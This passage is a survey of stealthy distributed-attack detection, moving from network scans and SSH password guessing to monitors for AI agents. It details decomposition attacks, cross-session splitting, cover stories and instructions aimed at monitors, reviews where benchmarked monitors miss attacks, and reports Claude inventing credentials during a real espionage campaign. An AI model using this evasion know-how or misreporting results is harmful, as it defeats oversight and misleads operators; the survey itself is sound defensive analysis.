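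Network addresses have since become a less reliable way to identify a sender. Under IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, a single network normally has an enormous block of addresses (a /64), and a machine can switch between them. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners and Their Adaption to BGP* (2025) covers 4.6 million packets that arrived at unused addresses over 12 weeks. The packets formed 168,000 sessions when grouped by individual source address, but 19,000 when grouped by block. Some scanners changed address for every port they tried, which would restart any count kept per address.

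Staniford, Hoagland and McAlerney (2002) designed a detector called SPICE for scans that are both slow and distributed. It gives each packet an anomaly score based on how unusual its combination of addresses and ports is at that site, so a packet to a rarely used port scores higher than one to the main web server. According to Jung and colleagues, SPICE collects packets over days or weeks and then looks for groups of related ones. It does this with simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes to the grouping. Early on, the search accepts some changes that make the grouping worse so that it doesn't get stuck, and it accepts fewer of them over time.

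SPICE therefore doesn't have to assume that related packets share a source. However, it needs a lot of computation and is more complex than Threshold Random Walk, and its operators lack a clear definition of what they are looking for. In the mailing-list post *Re: slow scans?*, Hoagland (2003) agreed that slow scans are hard to detect and often hard to define, and said that SPICE got around this by combining heuristics. Threshold Random Walk has a mathematical limit on its errors, but it only tests one source at a time.

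Another approach is to count the sources that contact each port, instead of the ports and machines that each source contacts. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025) applies this to machines infected with the Crackonosh malware. Each infected machine scans slowly, so it stands out very little on its own. But together the machines produce an unusually high ratio of sources to destinations on a port, because most ordinary scanners cover a whole block of addresses from one source. The method works best when Crackonosh accounts for most of the traffic on that port.

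The less each machine scans, the more machines the attacker needs to cover the same targets, and the number of machines can itself become evidence of a scan. This evidence helps only if few legitimate machines contact the same port, so it would be much less useful for detecting a scan of a popular web service.

### Counting failed logins across a whole site

Attackers constantly try to guess passwords for SSH, a protocol for logging in to a computer remotely. The usual defence is a program that bans an address after too many failed logins within a set time. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes an attack that stayed under such limits. One system received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses, and never more than 20 in an hour. The machines worked through an alphabetical list of usernames almost perfectly in step, which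 made it clear that they were part of the same attack.

*The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) described a botnet, a network of compromised computers under common control, that guessed SSH passwords at a low rate. Hansteen had recorded its activity since late 2008, and it apparently kept compromising Linux machines for several years even after it had received some media attention. In one campaign in the summer of 2010, 5,568 machines made about 23,000 guesses against decoy servers over 56 days, or about four guesses per machine.

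In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013), Javed and Paxson proposed a way to detect distributed password guessing without first linking the machines involved. Their method looks for a rise in failed logins across the whole site, then works out which sources were responsible. They tested it on the Berkeley laboratory's records from 2005 to 2012, which covered 2,243 SSH servers and 4,364 users. They first removed 7,476 sources that an ordinary rule could catch because they had failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour and never succeeded.

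The detector divides the site's password login attempts into consecutive blocks of 100 and counts the failures in each. Blocks of equal size are easier to compare than periods of time, which can contain different numbers of attempts. A 50% failure rate could easily be chance if two of four attempts failed during a quiet hour, but it is much stronger evidence of an attack if 25 of 50 failed. At Berkeley, normal blocks averaged seven failures, with a standard deviation of 4.24.

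The detector then keeps a cumulative sum, a statistic that engineers also use to notice small, lasting changes in a factory's output:

new sum = max(0, old sum + failures in this block − 12).

The 12 is the normal average of seven failures plus a margin of five, and the detector raises an alarm when the sum passes 20. A normal block lowers the sum by five on average, and the sum can't go below zero, so it stays near zero. If a distributed attack adds ten failures to every block, each block has about 17 failures and raises the sum by about five, so the sum passes 20 at the fifth block. The site saw about 500 password logins a day, so this takes roughly a day. By then the attackers have made about 50 guesses, and the alarm comes at the same point whether they used one machine or fifty.

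Because the cumulative sum can't go below zero, a long quiet period can't offset the evidence from a later attack. In Threshold Random Walk, by contrast, a source's early successes do count in its favour. But a few normal blocks still wipe out the evidence from a bad one, and if an attack is small enough compared with the site's legitimate logins, the sum keeps falling back to zero. Javed and Paxson chose their settings to limit an undetected attacker to an average of about 45 guesses a day. This limit applies to the whole site, so an attacker can't raise it by adding machines.

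A higher alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. Javed and Paxson calculated the trade-off from a statistical model of honest users' mistakes, shown here with the times that follow from five blocks a day:

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Blocks needed to detect the attack above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 blocks, about a month | 3 |
| 20 (the one they used) | 3,720 blocks, about two years | 5 |
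| 30 | 99,548 blocks, about 55 years | 7 |

The model's predicted false alarm rate was probably too low. One false alarm every two years would mean about four over the eight years, although the paper gives an expected total of 16, which doesn't follow from its own figures. When Javed and Paxson removed the attacks they could identify and ran the detector on the remaining data, it raised 12 false alarms, which is still a small number for eight years.

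After an alarm, the system must separate attackers from honest users who failed to log in at the same time. It first checks whether removing the single worst source makes the alarm disappear. This happened about three quarters of the time, and the system discarded those cases because the attack wasn't distributed. Next, it sets aside any combination of source and username that has logged in successfully before, even if the username is now slightly misspelled. On days with an attack, the check on past logins cleared about 100 honest combinations.

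For the sources that remain, an analyst looks for what Javed and Paxson call "coordination glue", such as a shared set of target servers or a shared username. The system reported 99 periods of attack, nine of which were false alarms. In 62 of the 90 genuine ones, the attacking machines targeted a common set of servers, and in 25 they all tried the username "root", the standard administrator account. The researchers could identify no common feature in the other three. They combined the 90 periods into 35 campaigns, some of which paused for days or months before resuming.

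Over the eight years, the procedure identified 9,306 attacking machines and wrongly flagged 37 harmless ones. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently missed one of them. The researchers had no complete list of attacks, so the procedure's recall is unknown.

A monitor that added up each source's failures across the site could have caught a large share of the campaigns, because many of the attacking machines tried a large number of servers. A monitor on any one server would have missed all of these machines, which averaged only about two attempts per server per hour. A few campaigns could be detected only by adding up failures from all sources across the site. In late 2009, for instance, 1,734 machines attacked five servers, and each made fewer than six attempts an hour. In another campaign, 88 machines tried six usernames that were all valid at the laboratory, which shows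 that the attacker had chosen this site deliberately.

Sixteen of the 35 campaigns also appeared in records from at least one of four other sites, usually with many of the same machines. During the late-2009 campaign, the attempts at Berkeley and at a decoy server in Norway sped up, slowed down and paused in the same pattern, with a delay between the two. An operator with data from several sites could use such patterns to link sources whose activity at any one site reveals little.

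The method needs login records from across the site in one place, a long history of successful logins, and a person to look for common features after each alarm. These are harder to supply than the computing power. Javed and Paxson found the manual work manageable because there were few alarms. A site with many times as many users would have more failed logins by legitimate users, which would make an attack harder to detect. It might need to divide its logins into smaller groups to notice an attack of the same size.

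Later work has looked for other links between machines. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr reasoned that an attacker who uses many machines will probably run the same software on all of them to save effort, so a defender who can identify the software may be able to connect the attempts. Such links are valuable because attacks can come from so many addresses. *Mining Threat Intelligence from Billion-scale* (2020) reports 7.9 billion attempts to guess SSH passwords and keys at a decoy network over 1,000 days, and 4.5 million different attacking addresses across all its data. An AI provider needs a similar way to link requests from different accounts.

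### When the attacker controls the timing

When traffic is encrypted, a monitor can often see only the size and timing of packets, and the attacker can change both. *immUNITY* (2026) puts detection into programmable switches and network cards, and explains that slow attacks are hard to find there because each connection contains only a few packets. The monitor may therefore need stored information about timing or repeated attempts to distinguish an attack from normal use.

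*NOS-Gate* (Bilal, Tariq and Ahmed, 2026) tested a detector for home Internet gateways against attackers who adjust their timing. Every 250 milliseconds, the detector measures how far each flow, a one-way stream of packets between two programs, has departed from its usual behaviour. These measurements feed a running value that decays over time, so several small departures close together can raise it as much as one large one. A second value rises after sustained suspicion and lowers the first, which prevents repeated alarms about the same event. The gateway acts only if at least three of the last eight measurements raised an alarm, and it then temporarily reduces the flow's share of the connection instead of blocking it.

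The detector needs no labelled examples of attacks. It monitors each flow for about 2.4 hours and sets the alarm threshold near the highest scores from that period. This method assumes that the traffic is mostly harmless, so an attacker who was already active during those hours could raise the threshold.

The test used seven simulated home networks with 32 devices each. The simulated attackers had to transfer a minimum amount of data while keeping the gaps between packets close to those of a normal device and adding little delay for other traffic. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, NOS-Gate missed one of 21 attacks, while the three other detectors missed three, five and five. NOS-Gate took about 2.1 microseconds to score each measurement, compared with 31 for the detector that missed three, but it was slower to raise an alarm on the hardest cases.

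With only 21 attacks, a lead of two over the runner-up is weak evidence, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is modest. The false-positive rate is per measurement, and a home with 64 flows produces 256 measurements a second, so a rate of 0.1% means roughly 900 false alarms an hour. The gateway therefore waits for three alarms out of eight before acting. But Bilal and colleagues measured the time to the first alarm, not the time until the gateway would act.

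"Slow" also means something different here than for port scans. Eight measurements cover two seconds, and the running value fades unless new evidence arrives. NOS-Gate is designed for attackers who disguise the timing of continuing traffic, whereas Threshold Random Walk sets no limit on the time between attempts. NOS-Gate also keeps a separate value for each flow. Bilal and colleagues note that an attacker could open many short flows, or spread the activity over several destinations, so that no single flow collects enough alarms. They did not test this, but suggest the gateway could also add up evidence by device or destination.

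## Monitors and benchmarks for tasks split across turns and sessions

People instruct AI agents in ordinary language, so a monitor for agents can often read what someone is asking for, while most network monitors could not. The monitor can read all the parts of a harmful task together when they are in one conversation, but the operator first has to collect them if they are in separate sessions. A model that reads the collected text can still miss the pattern.

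### Reading the whole conversation at every turn

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han et al., 2026) studies attacks in which someone splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking subtasks and gives them to a model one after another. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering systems, each with a split version. The split tasks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The researchers blame safety training that teaches a model to look for harm in the latest request rather than in the purpose of the series.

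The defence in *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) is a small, cheap language model that monitors the conversation from outside. After each turn, it reads the whole conversation so far and estimates the probability that the user has a harmful purpose. It halts the agent if the estimate passes a threshold that the operator has tuned on separate examples. The aim is to stop a harmful task at or before the turn that makes it harmful, without interrupting harmless ones.

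This monitor is stateful, but it stores the conversation instead of a running risk total. A step adds to a running total only if it looks at least slightly suspicious when it arrives. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation can reassess the first nine steps when the tenth reveals their purpose.

With carefully written instructions, the small monitor had a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and it cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. Yueh-Han and colleagues, who call the defence "surprisingly easy", report that the monitor remained robust when they added many random tasks to the conversations and used automated searches for ways around it.

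Rereading does get more expensive as a conversation grows. If each of *n* turns has *L* tokens (the word fragments that models process), the monitor reads

*L* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total.

Over 100 turns of 500 tokens, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes about 2.5 million tokens, compared with 50,000 if it read each turn once. Providers can store and reuse some of this computation, but a small model is still a sensible choice for a job repeated at every turn.

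Benchmarks now include, as a standard test, harmless requests placed between the parts of a harmful task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) does this in its harder set of divided tasks, where every second request is harmless and unrelated to the rest. This padding lowers the average suspicion per turn, but a monitor that rereads earlier turns still receives the harmful parts. The paper also notes that an agent often does smaller harm, such as obtaining credentials, several requests before the one that completes the goal. A monitor that recognises the goal only at the last step may prevent the final harm but not the earlier damage.

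A developer can also put the component that reads the history inside the agent. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a small encoder that compresses the conversation and earlier tool calls into a few internal signals, which it feeds to the agent's model before each action. To train it, they show the same model a version of the task with the harmful purpose stated openly, record the safe response, and teach the encoder to make the model respond the same way to the divided version. The attack success rate fell below 8% on three small open models, compared with around 20% to 34% for the strongest competing defence. It stayed below 7% with eight groups of tools that the encoder had not seen in training. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it.

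Both defences depend on all the parts being in one history. Yueh-Han and colleagues define the threat as subtasks that the agent carries out "in the same context", and Dai and colleagues let the attacker control the user's messages within one interaction. If the attacker puts each subtask in a new session, each conversation the monitor reads contains only one part, and the 93% figure does not cover that case.

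### Scoring each turn and combining the scores

Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that scores each turn and adds up the scores instead of rereading the text. They used a cumulative sum, like the one Javed and Paxson applied to failed logins, and scored each turn with a log-likelihood ratio, as in Threshold Random Walk.

In statistical theory, the cumulative sum detects attacks as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that scores average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins.

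That condition did not hold in their tests. They took 100 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its training should make it refuse) from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models. The monitor flagged only 12.11% of the successful ones. When the wording of each turn looks ordinary, the scores stay in the harmless range and the sum keeps returning to zero. The result doesn't apply to the monitor that rereads the conversation, because Pratap and colleagues supplied the summing rule themselves. A better scorer might also have produced higher sums, but no summing rule can recover evidence that the score for each turn leaves out.

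*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* tries to avoid this problem by measuring how the conversation changes. Its Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA) score combines three signals. The first is drift, the distance in meaning between the user's opening request and a summary of the conversation now. The second is a record of what the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place. Each new fact adds between 0.05, if it is public, and 0.35, if it is restricted. The third is whether the model has been refusing less often over the last six turns. With each signal on a scale from 0 to 1, the default formula is

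CRA score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × information revealed + 0.20 × decline in refusals,

and the system issues a warning at 0.45.

Only the second signal really accumulates. It rises faster as a profile nears completion, because the formula multiplies the weight of the known facts by the square of the share known. If a person has ten attributes of equal sensitivity and the model has revealed five, the signal is 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125. If the model has revealed all ten, the signal is 1.

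The developers tested the score on artificial conversations with eight user turns each. Half the conversations were attacks, and half were harmless conversations on similar topics. They also trained a small neural network to combine the three signals with other features, such as reply length. The table shows the results after a language model reworded the conversations to make them more varied. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

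| Type of attack | Weighted total | Trained network | Trained network that never saw this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited request in fragments | 0.971 | 0.735 | 0.167 |
| Gradual pressure on the model to comply | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.477 |
| Collecting sensitive details | 0.336 | 0.979 | 0.133 |
| All three together | 0.569 | 0.919 | not applicable |

The weighted total was excellent at detecting fragmented requests but nearly useless overall. To catch 90% of all attacks, it had to flag 72.5% of harmless conversations. It did worst on attacks that collect sensitive details, because many of the harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie. Those conversations contained more names and places than the attacks did, so the second signal rated them as riskier. The trained network flagged only 17.5% of harmless conversations at the same recall. But when the developers left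 one type of attack out of its training, it ranked that type below harmless conversations more often than above them, so they don't recommend it for unfamiliar kinds of attack.

The network did better on attacks written by people. On 750 human-written conversations that escalated gradually and 222 harmless ones, all with three user turns, it ranked an attack above a harmless conversation 92.9% of the time. But ranking is easier than setting a threshold in advance. A related version of the network ranked almost as well (91.9%), but with a threshold chosen on artificial data, it caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations.

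The paper's main result is that the network caught every attack in an artificial test set at a false-positive rate of at most 1%. This is hard to accept, because the same table lists a recall of 90% at a lower threshold, and raising a threshold can't increase recall.

Giving the transcript to GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, worked better on the artificial conversations, separating attacks from harmless conversations perfectly. The developers considered this impractical because of its price, its delay of one to three seconds, and the need to send private conversations to another company. But by their own estimate it cost about $0.0003 per conversation, or $300 per million. Their own signals take 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds in a 128-turn one, so they aren't always faster. A perfect score on artificial text is weak evidence.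 An older and smaller version of Llama Guard scored 0.996 on a set of artificial conversations but 0.695 on the human-written ones.

### When the parts are in separate sessions

In April 2026, *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* introduced CSTM-Bench, which tests monitors on attacks that continue across sessions. Ari Azarafrooz, of the security company Intrinsec AI, built the benchmark, which has two datasets of 54 artificial scenarios each. In each dataset, 26 scenarios contain an attack. These attack scenarios have 26 messages on average, about four of them harmful, and usually one message per session. Another 14 scenarios contain only ordinary work. The last 14 are harmless but resemble an attack, for example when a long series of routine approvals ends with a request to approve one more thing. Every scenario includes a short policy for the agent, such as a ban on sharing credentials,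 that defines what counts as a violation.

In the first dataset, Azarafrooz left the attacks as a language model had written them. For the second, a stronger model reworded the sessions a judge had flagged, trying to make each look acceptable by itself. It had to keep the details that connect the sessions, such as file paths and web addresses. The harmless scenarios are identical in both datasets.

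Azarafrooz compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a session judge, it read one session at a time, and a scenario counted as flagged if any of its sessions was flagged. As a full-log reader, it received every message from every session in order. In the third, it received a short list of messages from a memory that held up to 50 fragments.

| | Session judge | Full-log reader | Memory of 50 fragments |
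|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, original wording (of 26) | 26 | 23 | 25 |
| Attacks caught, reworded (of 26) | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| Ordinary harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The session judge caught every attack in the first dataset, so those attacks could be detected without linking sessions. It also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. These had about 17 sessions each, and one mistake in any session was enough to flag the whole scenario. If the errors were independent, an error rate of 1.4% per session would be enough to explain the three false alarms on ordinary work.

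The full-log reader caught fewer attacks despite having far more information. Even the longest log filled only 14.8% of the model's context window, so the logs were not too long for it. Azarafrooz attributes the result to dilution. The model gives a single verdict on the whole log, and a few suspicious messages among many normal ones make the log look like routine work with some oddities.

The reworded attacks fit this explanation. The session judge found nothing wrong with any session in 12 of them, and the full-log reader caught five of these by connecting details across sessions. But the full-log reader also missed six attacks in which the session judge, the same model reading one session at a time, still found at least one bad session.

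Dilution may not be the whole reason, because the two methods also had different instructions. The session judge raised alarms much more readily, as its false positives show, and that alone would let it catch some attacks the other method missed. A test of the effect of length would have to keep the instructions and the false-positive rate the same and change only the amount of harmless text.

The memory result is more convincing here because the memory caught more attacks than the full-log reader and raised fewer false alarms. Before a scenario starts, a model writes example messages that comply with the agent's policy. The system converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how far each new message is from the typical example. It stores a message only if it is more unusual than 90% of the examples, and gives it a weight based on how unusual it is. If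 the memory exceeds 50 entries, the system merges two similar ones, preferring pairs with a high combined weight. Sonnet then reads the stored messages in order of weight.

No attack scenario had more than 40 messages, so the memory never filled up during an attack. The test therefore shows the benefit of filtering out ordinary messages, ranking the rest and adapting the instructions. The memory is limited so that the system can handle thousands of sessions, but the test didn't measure how well it would choose what to discard at that scale. Experience with network monitors suggests that an attacker might also flood such a memory with unusual but harmless messages.

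With only 26 attacks, chance could also explain some of the differences. In the reworded dataset, the memory caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the full-log reader caught. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz advises readers to treat all the figures as indicating direction, not precise rates.

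The results also call for caution because Azarafrooz alone designed the benchmark, wrote the instructions and ran the tests, and his employer publishes a monitoring plugin that overlaps with the memory's design. He did not try to improve any of the instructions. The readers and the model that reworded the attacks were all Claude models, so the results may differ with models from other companies. The full-log reader and the memory method gave only one verdict per scenario, so their figures don't show whether an alarm would have come in time to stop the harm.

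Ranking messages also adds computation. Providers can reuse earlier computation for the beginning of a prompt if it hasn't changed, but new messages often reordered the memory, and on average only 44% of it could be reused from one check to the next.

A monitor that reads the log also reads text the attacker wrote. The attacker can split an instruction to the monitor across several sessions so that it only makes sense once the log joins them. The attacker can also claim in a final session that the earlier ones were an authorised exercise, which the monitor cannot verify from the log alone. CSTM-Bench includes both tactics and counts the attack as missed if the monitor withdraws an alarm because of such a claim.

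### Do prompts reveal more than logs?

Azarafrooz also offers a mathematical argument that monitors should examine prompts instead of the logs of what an agent did. An attacker's goal leads to prompts, the prompts lead to actions, and the actions leave entries in a log:

goal → prompts → actions → log.

Information can get lost at every arrow. For instance, an agent may refuse a request, or the file it looks for may not exist. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no later stage can then contain more information about the goal than an earlier one:

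I(goal; prompts) ≥ I(goal; actions) ≥ I(goal; log).

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only if the goal affects the actions and the log through the prompts alone. Suppose two users ask an agent in identical words to send a report to the address on file, but one of them has secretly changed that address through another system. Only the log shows where each report went. The condition also fails when the user's prompts are innocent but a document contains the harmful instruction, as in the memory-poisoning attacks that Leong studied, or when the agent pursues a harmful goal that nobody gave it. In those cases a monitor has to look at what the agent read and did.

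Even when the condition holds, the inequality shows only that the log contains no more information about the goal than the prompts do. Both may contain very little if someone words each request exactly as an honest user would. A model may also fail to use information it has. The 50-fragment memory is built entirely from the prompts, so by the same theorem it can't contain more information about the goal than the full set of prompts does. Yet the model caught 19 reworded attacks with the memory and 13 with the full set.

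CSTM-Bench cannot settle the question because all three methods read prompts and none reads a log of actions. The argument is a good reason for an operator to monitor prompts before any action has taken place, but not to ignore the logs, since prompts and logs together contain at least as much information as prompts alone.

### Linking sessions in a graph

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses actions instead. Its benchmark, released in May 2026, recreates parts of 24 real cyber-incident campaigns, including a 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Investigators directly observed the attackers using a language model in 13 of the campaigns. The evidence was weaker for five, and language model use was unconfirmed in the other six. The researchers divided each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments, each a separate request with no shared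 context, and made 100 variants of each campaign by changing details such as file names and addresses. They ran the attacks with simulated tools in an isolated environment and accepted only those that achieved their goal.

The detector represents each tool call and each result as a point in a graph and links related points. It links a call to its result, consecutive events in a session, and events that belong to the same session. Across sessions, it links events that mention the same file path, web address or machine. A link counts for less if many events share the resource, because otherwise a common temporary folder would connect almost everything. The detector also links commands with nearly identical text, in case the attacker changes all the names.

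The system then groups linked events into chains. One strong link, such as the one between a call and its result, is enough to join two events, while weak links join them only in combination. A classifier estimates the probability that each event belongs to an attack, and the chain's score is the highest of these probabilities. The classifier uses 121 features, such as which tool the agent used, whether the call succeeded, how many bytes went in and out, and which tools appear in neighbouring events. It doesn't read the text of the prompts.

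Mehta and colleagues tested seven classifiers and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of alarms that are correct. The four that learn directly from the graph scored between 0.936 and 0.956. The other three, which received the same features without the graph, scored between 0.878 and 0.905.

For single campaigns, the best classifier's scores ranged from 0.063 to 0.814, mostly because of differing base rates. The test for each campaign combined its attack events with all the harmless events, and some campaigns had far fewer attack events than others. The published accuracy implies that the classifier flagged about 5% of harmless events. At that rate, roughly 70% of the alarms would have been correct for the espionage campaign, which had many attack events, but only about 3% for the smallest campaign.

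The benchmark was also meant to show that a detector needs to look across sessions, but it lacks a fair comparison. The only detector limited to less than the full set of sessions is a judge that reads one prompt at a time, and it performs near chance because the researchers had selected fragments that such a judge accepted. They didn't test a judge that reads a whole session, or a version of the graph with links only inside sessions. Most types of link in the graph are inside sessions, so the links between sessions may contribute little to the high scores.

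A more basic problem is that the harmful records come from agents that really ran the tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the harmless ones, including the tool output. The researchers gave it targets for features such as output length, and replaced an early version that was almost trivial to tell apart from the attacks. But they acknowledge that other differences may remain, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising invented records. All 24 campaigns also contributed to both training and testing, so the results don't show how the detector would handle a new campaign.

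The graph's memory is also limited because links expire after a set period and the system drops the least recently seen resources. A long enough pause between sessions could therefore remove the connection. But none of the links requires the sessions to come from the same account.

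## Two campaigns spread over many sessions and accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its coding agent. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, was using the agent to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. This is the espionage campaign that Mehta and colleagues included in *FragBench*.

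In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them.

### How the espionage group divided its work

The group's operators built a framework, a program outside Claude that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The framework tracked each intrusion's progress, decided when to start the next phase, and combined results from different sessions. Because the framework held the whole plan, no single agent needed to know it.

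The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Some pieces of a split attack still look like hacking, and this cover story gave an innocent reason for them. Security firms do scan networks and test passwords for their clients, so the story could make a single request or a whole session look legitimate. Some attacks in CSTM-Bench rely on the same kind of claim.

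Judging by the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. According to a shorter account on Anthropic's website, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

The percentage apparently leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without it.

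People also had to check the agent's results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. These errors slowed the attackers down. They also make the agent's logs a poor record of the damage, because counting the thefts Claude reported would give too high a total.

### What gave the espionage group away

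According to the report, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) So the group split its work but did not space it out. By slowing down, it would have lost much of the speed that made an agent useful.

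Anthropic has not published the rule that raised the alarm, the period it covered or the grouping key. The word "sustained" suggests that evidence built up over time, but it could describe an automatic risk total or an analyst who noticed an unusually busy customer. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that the group had used sophisticated network infrastructure to get around Anthropic's safeguards and detection before the company caught it (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

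After the first alert, investigators spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. They banned accounts as they found them, told the affected organisations, and used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. They found that some work continued across sessions for several days. During the operation, Claude had also kept structured notes on the services it discovered and the passwords it collected, so that another operator could take over or resume the work after an interruption.

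Those notes could help an investigator connect the parts of the task, as can anything that carries results from one part of a split task to the next. The attackers' framework did much of the carrying out of Anthropic's sight, but Claude wrote the notes, so their text passed through Anthropic's systems.

Klein's team relied on other evidence to identify the group. He told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence on their own because millions of honest customers work the same hours. Klein said he couldn't reveal all of the team's evidence.

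Security researchers complained that they could not check Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont said it had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders search their own systems for the same attacker. He also said the techniques were off-the-shelf and existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in. According to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer.

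Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This answers the complaint that defenders had nothing to work with, but only for those with agreements, and it doesn't help anyone else verify the report. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists the campaign but calls the attacker's connection to China only "likely", whereas Anthropic expresses high confidence.

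Anthropic did not publish how many accounts or sessions the group used, or when the campaign began. For designers of stateful monitors, these omissions matter more than the missing indicators. The case is good evidence that attackers split real intrusions among agents and that a provider can eventually connect the pieces, but it offers very little evidence about which method of connecting them works.

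### Thousands of accounts, a few customers

Anthropic gave far more detail about its second case, which involved distillation, or training one model, usually a weaker one, on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax distilled Claude without permission, through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) noted that the boundary between such distillation and standard industry practice is blurred. The use of false accounts is easier to judge, because it broke Anthropic's terms of service regardless of what the labs did with the answers.

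Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

The company described different evidence for each lab:

| Lab | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
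|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Request metadata is the technical information that accompanies a request, apart from its text. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

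A shared payment method links accounts to one another, even if nobody knows who owns them, while a match with an employee's public profile identifies the owner. Linking the accounts is enough for a monitor to add up evidence across them. A company that wants to accuse a competitor publicly also needs the owner's name.

DeepSeek's accounts seemed to share work through load balancing, in which a program distributes requests among accounts to increase speed and reliability. This keeps each account's volume low, but it also makes the accounts behave alike. The password-guessing machines that Haugsness described had the same problem. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, and Anthropic says this variety made the coordination harder to detect.

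The text of the requests also helped. A single request for a careful, well-reasoned data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Researchers have built systems that look for such clusters automatically.

Shared infrastructure doesn't reliably link accounts to a single actor, because many customers can use the same proxy. When Anthropic later investigated accounts used by Alibaba, it found that some also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Adding up evidence by proxy network would combine several labs and possibly some harmless customers in one total, while adding it up by account would split each lab's activity into thousands of small totals.

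### How little each account had to do

The activity continued after the February disclosure. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs and counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone from May to July.

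Several of these disclosures give the number of accounts, the number of exchanges and the period, which is enough to work out a rough average for each account:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
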